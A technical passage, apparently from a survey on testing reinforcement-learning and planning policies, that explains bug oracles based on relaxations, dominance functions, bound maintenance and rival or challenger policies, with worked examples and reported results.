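Eniser and colleagues used search in LunarLander and found that at least 50% of the pool states from which the policy failed under the chosen seed were hopeless. According to Enişer, the search spent up to 15 minutes per state going through possible runs, and the share is high because random actions easily put the lander beyond recovery. If an oracle flagged every failure, at least half of its reports would therefore be false alarms.

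Most of the seed-bugs, on the other hand, seem to reflect bad decisions. For each one the basic oracle reported in LunarLander, Eniser and colleagues ran the policy 50 times from the test state and 50 times from the harder version. The policy failed less often from the harder version in 98% of cases. If the true failure rates had been equal, this would have happened in at most about half of them.

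The extended oracle produced by far the most reports, about 16,000 in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander by Enişer's count. One test state can produce hundreds of reports, each with a slightly different change to the surroundings, so the totals are a poor guide to how many separate faults the policies had.

### When the easier state is harder

The proof depends on $t$ being easier than $s$. If a supposed relaxation makes the task harder, the policy may fail on $t$ because of the added difficulty, and the bug report would be a false alarm.

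Removing a car is safe in Highway because the other cars ignore each other, but drivers on a real road react to the traffic around them. A slow lorry may be holding up a fast car. Once the tester removes the lorry, the fast car may arrive just as the policy changes lanes, so the moves that worked before now lead to a collision. There may be another safe way through, but it is no longer guaranteed.

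The relaxation in LunarLander is also less reliable than the one in Highway. Enişer argues that decisions that avoid a crash on the original ground also avoid one on the lowered ground. But a lander that repeats those decisions is still in the air when it reaches the old ground level, and it has to fire its engines again to land safely. A good policy can presumably do this from a slow descent, but every engine firing has a random effect, so success under the same seed isn't certain.

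Nothing in BipedalWalker depends on chance after the start, so a state with smoother ground is a valid relaxation as long as some policy can cross that ground. Some policy almost certainly can, unless the robot is already falling. The definition doesn't require that policy to copy the old movements, which may not work because the feet would meet the smoother ground at different moments.

Gross and colleagues reused the method in 2026 to demonstrate their testing tool, Gimitest. Their policy plays Cart Pole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and their relaxation reduces the angle at which the pole leans. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger angle but not from the smaller one.

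A smaller angle can be harder, however. Suppose the pole leans to the right but is swinging left just fast enough to come to rest upright. If the tester sets the angle to zero and keeps the swing, the pole starts upright and falls to the left. A good policy can correct this if the swing is gentle, so many of the reports are probably right. For fast swings, the tester would have to check that the pole can still be saved.

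Making the harder state too hard does less damage. If the tester adds a car so close that a crash is inevitable, the policy fails from that state and the oracle reports no bug. The test is wasted, but it doesn't cause a false alarm.

Researchers can check a supposed relaxation by having people try it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, did this with changed versions of 15 Atari video games. More than 120 people each practised a game, played it for 15 minutes and then played the changed version for another 15. Scores rose in 13 games, but fell slightly in *Bankheist* and more clearly in *MsPacman*.

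In *Bankheist*, the change raised the reward for each robbery but also had police cars chase the player constantly, so the game became easier in one way and harder in another. In *MsPacman*, it altered the maze, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that players may have been tired or learned routes that no longer worked. Human scores are therefore only a rough check. They measure how well people adapted in 15 minutes, whereas the definition concerns the best any policy could do.

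### Easier but unfamiliar

Learned policies did much worse than people on the same changes. Among the policies that play directly from the screen image, IMPALA held up best, but it still lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. One change stopped all the traffic in *Freeway*, a game where a chicken has to cross a road, so that crossing became trivial.

In *Pong*, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, and policies learn to read the ball's height from the paddle. Blüml and colleagues made the paddle stand still while the ball travels towards the policy's side. This should not make the game harder, but it removes the cue the policies depend on, and their performance drops.

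Failures like these are consistent with the proof. They are bugs by the definition because another policy could do better in the changed game. Whether they matter depends on where the policy will be used. The standard *Pong* opponent never stands still, so an engineer who only needs a policy for standard *Pong* could reasonably ignore the problem. That argument is weaker for a vehicle, which may well meet stationary traffic even if its training never included any.

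The small changes in π-fuzz largely avoid this difficulty. A Highway state with one fewer car is still an ordinary Highway state, and the policy's training probably included many like it.

### Chance differences in failure rates

The proof for bugs assumes exact failure probabilities, but the bug oracle estimates them from 50 runs. It also compares the test state with up to 500 harder versions and reports a bug if even one of them looks better.

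Suppose a policy drives as well as possible but still crashes in 10% of runs from the test state. It crashes equally often from every harder version, because the added cars are too far away to matter. Suppose also that the test state produces only one crash in its 50 runs. The chance that a given harder version produces none is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Over 500 harder versions, the chance that at least one produces none is about 92%, and the oracle would then report a bug that doesn't exist. If the test state had produced the expected five crashes, a false alarm would be almost certain.

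It is hard to tell how much this affected the results. In LunarLander, the bug oracle reported only slightly more states than the basic seed-bug oracle, so few such errors were possible. In Highway, it reported several hundred more. Eniser and colleagues infer from their proof that the perfect oracle would also flag all of these states, but this follows only if the failure rates are exact. They left statistical confidence bounds to future work.

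A simple precaution is to rerun the policy from the two states that produced a bug report, with new seeds and many more runs. Li (2025) instead sets a threshold that the difference between two results must exceed, and proposes an automated way to choose thresholds that aims for no false alarms and as few missed bugs as possible. Using the same seeds for both states also removes some noise. In Enişer's LunarLander example, the policy plays ten games from the original state and ten from a state with lower ground, using the same ten seeds, and must win at least as often on the lower ground. With only ten games per state, one extra loss on the lower ground is still weak evidence of a bug.

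Sharing seeds works only if the simulator uses its random numbers in the same way in both runs. If it draws one number per car at every step, removing a car shifts all the later draws, and the same seed produces different traffic. The policy may succeed in one run and fail in the other simply because the traffic was different.

### When the policy fails in both states

The relaxation-based oracles detect a bug only if the policy does better from a harder version of the test state. If it crashes from the test state and from every harder version the tester tries, they detect nothing, even if any competent driver would have avoided the crash.

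A very bad policy can therefore escape detection. One that accelerates into the nearest car from every state fails every test, so it never does better in a harder state than in an easier one and gets no bug reports, just like a perfect driver. Testers also have to check the failure rate. If it is high, they need an oracle that doesn't depend on the policy's own successes, such as a planner that can show a crash was avoidable by finding a safe route past the cars.

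## Can the comparisons be derived automatically?

Eniser and colleagues decided by hand which changes make a game easier, and a designer can get such judgements wrong. In classical planning, a program can derive these judgements from the written description of the task. Eisenhut and colleagues built test oracles this way in 2023. Their oracles also quantify how much easier one state is than another, which lets them catch bugs they would miss if they only compared which state is easier.

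### Simulation between states

State $t$ simulates state $s$ if anything the policy could do from $s$ is also possible from $t$. More exactly, a relation $\preceq$ between states is a simulation if, whenever $s \preceq t$ and an action leads from $s$ to $s'$, the same action leads from $t$ to some $t'$ with $s' \preceq t'$. For planning, $t$ must also be a goal state whenever $s$ is one.

In the two-parcel example, the van is at the depot with both parcels on board in $s$ and only B's in $t$. Every drive possible from $s$ is also possible from $t$, and after the same drives, the van that started with one parcel never has more left to deliver than the van that started with two. Any plan that works from $s$ therefore works from $t$, so $t$ is a relaxation of $s$. A program can establish this by checking the actions one at a time, so nobody has to tell it that fewer parcels mean less work.

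Copying every action is a stricter requirement than testers need, because they only care about the cost of reaching the goal. A dominance relation requires only that the best plan from $t$ cost no more than the best plan from $s$, even if the two plans share no actions.

In 2017, Torralba, in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning*, replaced this yes-or-no relation with a number. A dominance function $D$ assigns a value to each pair of states such that, whenever the goal is reachable from $s$,

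$$D(s,t) \le V^{*}(s) - V^{*}(t).$$

If $D(s,t)$ is 3, the cost of reaching the goal is at least 3 lower from $t$ than from $s$. If it is −2, the cost from $t$ may be higher than from $s$, but by at most 2. A value of −∞ gives no information about the pair. For the van, the lowest cost is 8 with both parcels and 7 with only B's, so $D(s,t)$ can be at most 1 and $D(t,s)$ at most −1.

Torralba computed numbers that measure dominance between states to speed up planners, which can skip a state if they have already seen one that dominates it. These numbers are also useful for testing policies.

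### Computing the numbers without solving the task

Finding the exact difference between two best costs would require finding both, which testers are trying to avoid. Torralba's method instead splits the task's variables into groups, called factors, that are small enough to analyse completely.

His example is a truck that has to take parcels from town A to town B. Driving, loading and unloading each cost 1. The truck's position is one factor, and each parcel's position is another, with three possible values: at A, in the truck or at B.

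Within a factor, the program starts with values of $D_i$ that are probably too high and lowers them until they are consistent. To check a pair $s_i$ and $t_i$, it takes each action $a$ that is possible from $s_i$ and looks for the best response $b$ from $t_i$. The response may be to do nothing, and it may include extra moves that affect no other factor, as long as $c(b)$ includes their cost. The value has to satisfy

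$$D_i(s_i,t_i) \le \min_{a}\,\max_{b}\,\left[D_i(s_i',t_i') + c(a) - c(b) + E_i(a,b)\right],$$

where $s_i'$ and $t_i'$ are the results of $a$ and $b$, and $E_i(a,b)$ bounds how much better or worse off the other factors are if $b$ replaces $a$. If the current value is too high, the program lowers it. One change can make other values too high, so it repeats the checks until nothing changes.

Suppose one parcel is in the truck and the other is at B. Unloading the first parcel at B costs 1, and the best response for the second is to do nothing, which costs 0. Both parcels are then at B, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. No other action gives a lower total, so being at B is worth 1 more than being in the truck. In the same way, being in the truck is worth 1 more than being at A. For the truck itself, the value is −1 in both directions, because a single drive can always take it to the right town.

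To compare two complete states, the program adds up the values of the factors:

$$D(s,t) = \sum_i D_i(s_i,t_i).$$

Suppose the truck is at B and a parcel is at A in state $s$, while in state $t$ the truck is at A with the parcel on board. The sum is −1 + 1 = 0, so reaching the goal from $t$ takes no more actions than from $s$. The true difference is 2, since the best plan takes 4 actions from $s$ (drive, load, drive, unload) and 2 from $t$ (drive, unload). Torralba proved that the sum never exceeds the true difference, but it can be much smaller because the analysis treats the factors separately.

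The slow part of the computation happens once per task, and comparing two states then takes only a few additions. Larger factors capture more interactions between variables but take longer to analyse. Eisenhut and colleagues limited each factor to 10,000 transitions and report that higher limits slowed the computation with little or no benefit.

### The bug criterion

Suppose the policy reaches the goal from $s$, and $D(s,t)$ is not −∞. Eisenhut and colleagues prove that $t$ is a bug if

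$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi}(t) < D(s,t).$$

The proof takes one line:

$$V^{*}(t) \le V^{*}(s) - D(s,t) \le V^{\pi}(s) - D(s,t) < V^{\pi}(t).$$

The first step is the definition of a dominance function, the second holds because no policy can beat the best cost from $s$, and the third is the criterion with its terms rearranged.

For example, suppose the policy's plan costs 10 from $s$ and 9 from $t$, and $D(s,t)$ is 3. The best cost from $s$ is at most 10, so the best cost from $t$ is at most 7. The policy's plan from $t$ costs 9, so $t$ is a bug with a gap of at least 2. A tester who knew that $t$ was easier than $s$, but not by how much, would have missed this bug because the policy's plan costs less from $t$ than from $s$.

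Now suppose the policy's plan has cost 10 from $s$ and 13 from $t$, and $D(s,t)$ is −2. The best cost from $t$ is at most 12, so $t$ is again a bug, this time with a gap of at least 1. Here $t$ may well be the harder state. For example, it could contain an obstacle that $s$ lacks, provided that going around it never adds more than 2 to the cost. The obstacle would then account for at most 2 of the 3 extra units in the policy's plan from $t$.

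If the policy never reaches the goal from $t$, its cost there is infinite, and any successful run from a comparable $s$ confirms a bug. Hand-made relaxations also fit the criterion, as a function whose value is 0 when $t$ is known to be easier than $s$ and −∞ otherwise, so they can't use either of the two cases above.

The tester learns that a plan with a cost of at most 7 exists but doesn't get the plan itself. This is enough to report a bug but less helpful for repairing the policy. However, the automatic comparisons don't rely on a designer to judge which state is easier, so every reported bug is real if the planning description is correct.

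### Morphing a test state

The first family of oracles in the 2023 paper follows the design of π-fuzz. A state-morphing oracle takes a test state $t$, changes one variable to obtain a state $s$, and keeps $s$ if $D(s,t)$ is not −∞. It then runs the policy from a random selection of the states it kept and reports $t$ as a bug if any of them meets the criterion.

The oracle changes only one variable because a single factor of −∞ makes the sum over the factors −∞, and this becomes more likely as more variables change. The morphed states don't have to be reachable from the task's initial state. If the policy does badly in an unreachable state, the comparison is wasted, but it can't cause a false alarm, since the proof only uses runs from $s$ that reach the goal.

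Running the policy is slow, so the oracle stops a run once it can no longer prove a bug. If the policy's cost from $t$ is 9 and $D(s,t)$ is 3, the run from $s$ must cost less than 12 to prove one. When the cost reaches 12, the oracle moves on to the next state. Even so, Eisenhut and colleagues could try at most 10 morphed states per test state, compared with up to 500 harder versions in the games.

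### Bounds that spread from state to state

A state-morphing oracle discards most of what it learns. After testing one state, it starts again with new morphed states and new policy runs. The second family, bound-maintenance oracles, keeps a record $u(t)$ of the lowest cost known to be sufficient from each state. Initially $u(t)$ is infinite. When the policy reaches the goal from $t$, the cost of its plan becomes the first finite bound. The oracle then compares $t$ with the states it has already tested and updates the bounds in both directions:

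$$u(t) \leftarrow \min\bigl(u(t),\, u(s) - D(s,t)\bigr), \qquad u(s) \leftarrow \min\bigl(u(s),\, u(t) - D(t,s)\bigr).$$

Whenever a bound falls below the policy's own cost from that state, the state is a bug.

*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. If reaching the goal from $s$ costs at most 5 and $D(s,t)$ is 2, reaching it from $t$ costs at most 3. Suppose the policy's run from $t$ cost 6, so $t$ is a bug. If an earlier run passed through a state $r$ and reached $t$ with one action of cost 1, reaching the goal from $r$ costs at most 4. The policy's run from $r$ cost 7, so $r$ is also a bug. The new bound on $r$ may in turn lower the bound on a state that resembles $r$, even if the oracle has already tested that state without finding a bug.

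These updates need no extra policy runs. The oracle also includes the states the policy passes through on its way to the goal, so one run can supply dozens of bounds.

### Adding search results

Comparing policy runs can miss bugs, because the criterion can only be met if the gap between the policy's cost and the best cost is larger at $t$ than at $s$. Suppose the policy's costs are 10 from $s$ and 9 from $t$, the best costs are 6 and 5, and $D(s,t)$ is 1. The policy's cost is 4 too high from each state, but its two costs differ by 1, as they should, so the comparison doesn't detect the excess.

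A search can break the tie. If a planner finds the plan of cost 6 from $s$, the oracle lowers $u(s)$ to 6 and $u(t)$ to 5. This confirms both states as bugs, although the planner worked on only one. A planner also helps when a policy fails everywhere. The policy's runs supply no finite bounds, but a single plan gives the oracle a bound it can propagate to other states.

Eisenhut and colleagues added search in two ways. First, they ran a short greedy search from each test state, which always continues from the state that looks closest to the goal and stops after at most 1,000 steps. Reaching any state with a known bound is enough, even if it isn't the goal. Second, they called a separate search-based oracle when the bounds alone didn't confirm a bug. They used the plan improver Aras for states from which the policy reached the goal and hill climbing, a fast planning method, for the rest.

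### Results on nine planning domains

The experiment used the ASNet policies and benchmark tasks of Steinmetz and colleagues, excluding the Spanner domain. Each task had up to 200 test states, and each oracle had four hours per task, including the time to compute the dominance function. To compare the oracles fairly, Eisenhut and colleagues calculated the percentage of states flagged using only the states that every compared oracle processed. The table shows this percentage for six of the nine domains.

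| Domain | Morphing | Bounds, no search | Greedy search alone | Bounds with greedy search | Aras with hill climbing | Combination | All oracles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 43.9 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 20.1 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
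| Matching Blocksworld | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Both greedy-search columns use 1,000 steps. The combination uses 100 steps and then Aras with hill climbing.

Combining the two sources of information helps most clearly in Gripper. Bounds from policy runs flagged 32.9% of the states and greedy search flagged 64.0%, but together they flagged 84.0%, about as many as any oracle found. In Storage, nearly all the flagged states came from the search.

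Adding the dominance function to Aras and hill climbing raised the share from 54.5% to 58.1% in Satellite and made a smaller difference in Matching Blocksworld. In the other four domains, the gain was at most 0.1 percentage points. Eisenhut and colleagues also report gains in Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and VisitAll. The combination is therefore a safe choice, but on many of these benchmarks a tester with enough time would have found almost as many bugs without comparing any states.

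Speed is the stronger argument for the comparisons. Bound maintenance generally found bugs sooner than the search-based oracles, apart from the short greedy search. In six domains, at least one search-based oracle had found clearly more bugs by the end, but in three of those (Blocksworld, Scanalyzer and Transport) it took over half an hour to catch up with bound maintenance. An engineer who repeatedly tests and retrains a policy may care more about the bugs found in the first half hour than about those found in the fourth hour.

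The combination was successful except in Blocksworld, where lookahead flagged more states. Forcing the first two actions may be enough to get the policy out of a loop, whereas the bounds can only help if the oracle has already found a way to the goal from a comparable state.

### Where dominance functions are informative

Newer results show even larger differences between domains. In 2026, Sievers and colleagues ran bound maintenance without search on ten domains. On completed runs in Miconic, the elevator benchmark, bound maintenance flagged 46.8% of the states, about three times as many as Aras. In Blocksworld and Ferry, it flagged only 0.3%.

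The oracle became stronger when combined with a short search, Aras and hill climbing. On completed runs, the combined oracle's largest leads over Aras were in Miconic (51.9% against 15.2%), Satellite (47.0% against 32.1%) and Transport (36.9% against 30.1%). In the other seven domains, its lead was at most 1.2 percentage points.

The likely reason is that some tasks split into factors much better than others. In an elevator task, a passenger's arrival is progress wherever the other passengers are. In Blocksworld, whether a block is in a good place depends on what is underneath it and what has to go on top, so an analysis that looks at small groups of variables can seldom show that one position is better than another.

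Bugs can be easier to confirm when the policy fails to reach the goal, because any finite bound proves that the goal was reachable. In Transport, the policy failed from 282 of the states that every oracle processed. Bound maintenance without search confirmed 91.5% of these failures as bugs, while hill climbing confirmed 64.9%. One successful run from a comparable state was often enough to confirm a bug when the planner found no plan.

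Dominance functions rarely answer questions without help from runs or searches. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 3,178 questions about whether a given action starts an optimal plan in planning benchmarks. Dominance functions answered 314, whereas the best search methods answered more than 1,600. The paper's main search algorithm did not answer about 70 of those 314, all of which came from three domains.

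### Tasks without a written model

The computation needs a complete planning description of the task. The games in the previous section came only with simulators, which can show what happens after an action but not which variables the action depends on. For robots and vehicles, somebody would have to write the description first.

In *MDPMORPH*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) automate part of the work without such a description. They wrote nine general relations that compare two runs from slightly different starting states. The relations rest on assumptions about the environment, chiefly that small changes to a state or action have only limited effects on what follows. A training procedure then sets the thresholds for each environment. They tested the relations on 80 deliberately damaged copies of policies for Cart Pole, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. The average detection rates were 73%,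 93% and 87% respectively, and every damaged copy violated at least one relation.

The automated training procedure assumes that the current policy is correct and chooses thresholds that the policy passes. The trained relations can therefore show that a later version has got worse, but they can't find bugs in the version used to set the thresholds. A dominance function doesn't require this assumption.

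### Tasks that depend on chance

For their oracles, Eisenhut and colleagues assume that each action has one certain outcome, and they leave probabilistic planning to future work. Tollund and Torralba (2026) have since taken a step toward it in *Dominance Pruning and Heuristics in Optimal Adversarial Non-Deterministic Planning*, where they judge a plan by its worst-case cost, as if an opponent chose the outcome of every action.

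In the non-deterministic version, $t$ dominates $s$ only if, for each action from $s$, there is an action from $t$ whose possible outcomes are each at least as good as some outcome of the action from $s$. The worst outcome from $t$ is then no worse than the worst outcome from $s$. As in the deterministic case, a program can compute the relation factor by factor.

Tollund and Torralba used the relation to speed up planning and didn't test any policies, but it would support a simple bug criterion. If $t$ dominates $s$ and the policy's worst-case cost is higher from $t$ than from $s$, then $t$ is a bug for the worst-case objective. The relation is only yes-or-no, so it couldn't expose the two numerical examples above. It also doesn't cover average costs or failure probabilities, which are usually what matters when bad luck is possible but rare.

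### Slow policies

Even for tasks with a complete model and deterministic outcomes, the time it takes to run the policy limits how many comparisons an oracle can make. ASNets are especially slow, which probably put morphing at a disadvantage because it needs new runs for every test state. Eisenhut and colleagues expect morphing to do better with faster policies, since it could try far more than 10 morphed states in the same time, but they didn't test this. Bound maintenance is less sensitive to the policy's speed because it reuses old runs. It also doesn't depend on the type of network, and the 2024 experiments applied the combined oracle to graph neural networks as well as ASNets.

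## Can a rival policy stand in for the missing answer?

The comparisons so far run one policy from two states, but a tester can also run two policies from the same state. If the second policy does better, the first has a bug there. This test requires neither a planner nor a rule about which states are easier.

Software engineers call this differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) applied it to C compilers by giving several of them the same program and comparing the results. A difference is only a candidate bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler, so two different results can both be acceptable.

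With policies, the testing objective shows which run was better. Suppose a rival van policy drives from the depot to A and then to B at a cost of 8, while the tested policy spends 12. Writing $\pi'$ for the rival,

$$V^{*}(s) \le V^{\pi'}(s) < V^{\pi}(s),$$

so the gap is at least 4. The rival doesn't have to be good overall. It could fail to deliver anything from every other state, and this one run would still prove the bug. A rival is simply another source of the better solution that a tester needs to confirm a bug.

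### Earlier versions as rivals

Engineers can get rival policies from ordinary training by saving copies of the network along the way. Sievers and colleagues tested one ASNet policy per planning domain against 20 other versions from the same training process.

Running all 20 rival policies from every test state would take too long, so the oracle runs at most five per state. It records how often each rival has exposed a bug and tries the most successful ones first. Every rival starts with a perfect record so that untried ones also get a chance to run. The oracle also stops a rival's run once its cost reaches the tested policy's cost.

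Rivals can expose a bug even if none of them does better than the tested policy from the test state. Suppose fewer steps are better, and the tested policy takes 6 steps to reach an intermediate state $t$ and 5 more to reach the goal, for a total of 11. One rival reaches $t$ in 4 steps but then loops without reaching the goal. Another needs 13 steps from the test state but only 3 from $t$. Following the first rival to $t$ and the second from there takes 4 + 3 = 7 steps.

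The extended oracle finds such combinations by recording cost bounds, as bound maintenance does, but for every policy's runs. It also starts rival policies from randomly chosen states along the tested policy's run.

The table gives, for seven of the ten domains, the percentage of test states that the oracles confirmed as bugs. "Earlier methods" means dominance functions, a short search, Aras and hill climbing combined, and "rivals" means the extended oracle.

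| Domain | Completed runs: earlier methods | Completed runs: rivals | Completed runs: both | Failed runs: earlier methods | Failed runs: rivals | Failed runs: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 33.4 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 48.1 | 35.4 | 75.0 |
| Miconic | 51.9 | 61.2 | 63.2 | no failures | no failures | no failures |
| Transport | 36.9 | 47.1 | 56.3 | 98.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Satellite | 47.0 | 36.1 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 100 | 100 |
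| Floortile | 31.6 | 23.3 | 32.4 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Rovers | 37.5 | 29.3 | 37.7 | 99.4 | 44.1 | 99.2 |
| Sokoban | 28.5 | 5.3 | 28.5 | 73.2 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

Rival policies helped most in Blocksworld, where dominance functions are rarely informative. In completed runs, they confirmed about twice as many bugs as the earlier methods did. In failed runs, rivals and the earlier methods together did far better than either alone.

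Most of this came from comparing whole runs, which alone flagged 65.3% of the completed runs in Blocksworld. Combining parts of runs added at most about 5 percentage points on completed runs in any domain. The largest gain on failed runs was 10 percentage points, in Transport.

Many of the Blocksworld bugs are probably small. When Sievers and colleagues ran ten policies from each task's initial state and kept the best plan, the average cost fell only from 189.2 to 186.2. In other domains, the policies differed in which tasks they could solve at all. In Childsnack, the tested policy solved 42 of 60 tasks and the ten policies together solved 53.

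### Training a challenger from test logs

Saved versions aren't always available, for instance if the policy comes from another company. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead train a rival from the tested policy's own behaviour. Their tool, Delta, searches for safety failures for two hours and records every state, action and reward. It then trains a "challenger" on these logs by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records and no further interaction with the environment. Delta runs both policies from the same starting states and reports an issue whenever the challenger collects more reward.

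A policy trained on another's behaviour can surpass it because the logs contain good and bad runs from many starting states, and the challenger can learn to combine the good parts. If the tested policy starts well in one run and finishes well in another, the challenger may do both. Training the challenger took far less time than training the original policy.

He and colleagues compared three training methods. Behavioural cloning (BC) imitates the logged actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) searches for the most rewarding actions among those that resemble the logged ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) gives low value estimates to actions that are rare in the logs, so that the challenger doesn't choose them because their value was overestimated.

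The five environments were three simple control tasks (Cart Pole, MountainCar and Acrobot) and two simulated robots (Hopper and Walker2D). In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing up to a target height. Hopper, which has one leg, and Walker2D, which has two, have to move forward. The table gives averages over five challengers for each method and environment.

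| Environment | Tested policy's mean reward | BCQ challenger's mean reward | Issues: BC | Issues: BCQ | Issues: CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 495.7 | 496.0 | 79 | 106 | 84 |
| MountainCar | −129.8 | −128.2 | 1,243 | 3,752 | 2,144 |
| Acrobot | −81.3 | −84.2 | 2,900 | 5,450 | 4,811 |
| Hopper | 3,162.3 | 3,204.4 | 1,232 | 1,739 | 875 |
| Walker2D | 3,925.5 | 4,004.0 | 1,251 | 1,543 | 779 |

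BCQ challengers found the most issues in every environment, about 2,518 on average. A rival doesn't have to be better overall to expose issues, since in Acrobot the BCQ challengers had the lowest average reward of the three kinds and scored below the tested policy.

Even challengers trained by behaviour cloning exposed more than 1,300 issues per environment on average. They are trained to imitate the logged behaviour, not to improve on it, so many of their wins may come from imitation errors that happened to help. Such a win still proves that the tested policy was not optimal from that state, but it doesn't show that the challenger learned anything useful about the task.

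Delta also found 50.2% more issues on average than the best of three existing testing tools in each environment. He et al. gave those tools the same BCQ challenger as a test oracle, so the figure measures how well Delta searches for starting states. It doesn't show that a challenger is a better oracle than a planner or a relaxation.

### When any difference counts

Delta reports an issue if

$$R(\text{challenger}) > R(\text{tested policy}) + \delta,$$

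where $R$ is the total reward of a run and $\delta$ is a threshold that the tester can set. He and colleagues used $\delta = 0$ in all their experiments. In MountainCar, each step costs one point, so reaching the hilltop a single step sooner is enough. In Hopper, a very slight increase in speed counts as much as avoiding a fall.

These reports are correct under the definition of a bug, since any difference proves a gap. But the number of reports is a poor measure of how badly the policy behaves. The 3,752 issues in MountainCar came from starting states in only 58 cells of a fine grid, and when He and colleagues grouped the tested policy's runs by similarity, they found three or four patterns of behaviour. The 1,543 issues in Walker2D showed hundreds of patterns.

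The comparison also assumes that the policy and the environment are deterministic, so one run from each starting state is enough. If either is random, the challenger may win by luck. In such cases, He and colleagues propose running each policy five times and reporting an issue only if the challenger's rewards are higher at the 5% significance level. On a version of Hopper with random gusts of wind, this produced 88 reports in two hours, compared with 1,739 in ordinary Hopper.

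The 5% level applies to each state separately, though. With five runs each, two equally good policies would trigger a report in about 4.8% of states, so a search through 2,000 states would produce roughly 95 false alarms. These reports need the same kind of reruns as reports from the relaxation-based bug oracle.

### Checking that a failure was avoidable

A rival policy can also filter out impossible tests. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares several fuzzers, which are tools that generate test states by changing earlier ones. For this comparison, the researchers had to know which of the crashes the fuzzers found were avoidable. In the driving simulator CARLA, 66 numbers describe each test situation, and nobody can list all the combinations that make the task impossible. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a crash only if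 a separately trained "validation policy" completed the task from the same situation.

The researchers chose the most reliable validation policies they could find. In random tests, these policies failed 0% of the time in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and 2.5% of the time in CARLA. The policies being tested failed 1.1% of the time in MountainCar, 1.6% in BipedalWalker and 7.2% in CARLA.

Kang and colleagues call the check conservative because it discards every crash that the validation policy can't avoid either. If the tested policy also fails in every CARLA situation where the validation policy fails, the check would discard about a third of the tested policy's failures in random tests (2.5 out of 7.2). Some of those crashes may be unavoidable, but others may result from mistakes that both policies make.

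Betten and colleagues use a group of policies to choose tests that engineers can reuse on policies they haven't trained yet. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), scores each test's difficulty as the share of policies that fail it. If 12 of 15 policies fail a test, its score is 0.8. If all of them fail, the score is zero, because the test may be impossible. Each test fixes the random seed, so a pass proves only that the task is possible under that seed.

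They tried the method on small versions of four Atari games, choosing tests with 15 policies and checking them on 20 others of similar strength. The alternative method collected one policy's failures and kept those that another policy could avoid. Tests chosen by difficulty score raised the average failure rate among the 20 policies by 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game and how the candidate tests were generated. Adding policies steadily increased the computation needed but changed the tests less and less.

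Taking only the tests with the highest scores can favour whatever one policy does differently. In the game *Asterix*, the 2,500 hardest tests had a failure rate of about 95%, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes. MPTCS avoids this by grouping tests according to how the policies behave on them and keeping only the hardest test in each group. In *Asterix*, this spread the passes almost evenly over the 20 policies.

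### Shared blind spots

All these methods miss a bug if the rival makes the same mistake as the tested policy. Policies with the same design and training are especially likely to share mistakes.

Betten and colleagues used the same algorithm to train all the policies for a given game, and how often the policies failed in the same states depended heavily on the game. In states where one policy failed, about 25% of the other policies also failed in *Breakout*, compared with about 88% in *Space Invaders*. The *Space Invaders* policies also failed to solve more than half of the candidate tests. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of these unsolved tests are impossible, but the policies' failures alone can't establish this, particularly in a game where the policies fail together so often.

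Saved versions of one policy have even more in common. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) observe that policies from earlier in training "fail more often but in related ways", and they use this to find rare failures. In one task, a simulated human body had to stay on its feet, and a typical fully trained policy fell about once in 110,000 random tests. They trained a network to predict failures, using data collected while the policy was still learning and fell more often. When they tested the final policy from starting states the network rated as risky, they typically found a fall within about 33 runs.

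Earlier versions therefore predict well where the final policy will fail, but for the same reason they may be poor rivals there. The Sokoban results of Sievers and colleagues fit this explanation. Earlier methods proved that at least 73.2% of the tested policy's failures were avoidable, but the rivals exposed only 6.1%. Ten policies together solved 8 of the 43 Sokoban tasks, one more than the tested policy solved alone.

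Independent development helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. They ran a million tests on each version, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. Yet several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if they failed independently, and on some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson therefore questioned accepting a result as correct because two programs agree on it.

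### When the challenger never wins

A challenger, like the other oracles, can confirm bugs but can't rule them out. If it never does better, this doesn't "validate" the tested policy as near-optimal, which is the reason He et al. give for calling Delta useful even in that case.

For example, suppose the van goes from the depot to B first in every logged run. A BCQ challenger favours actions that resemble the logged ones, so it will probably send the van to B first too. Both policies then have a cost of 12, and Delta reports nothing, although a plan with a cost of 8 exists.

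He and colleagues reply that thorough safety testing makes the logs diverse. Such testing does add more starting states, but a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the logs contain no outcomes for the other actions it could have taken there. Elsewhere in the paper, He and colleagues more accurately describe their counts as a lower bound on the number of issues.

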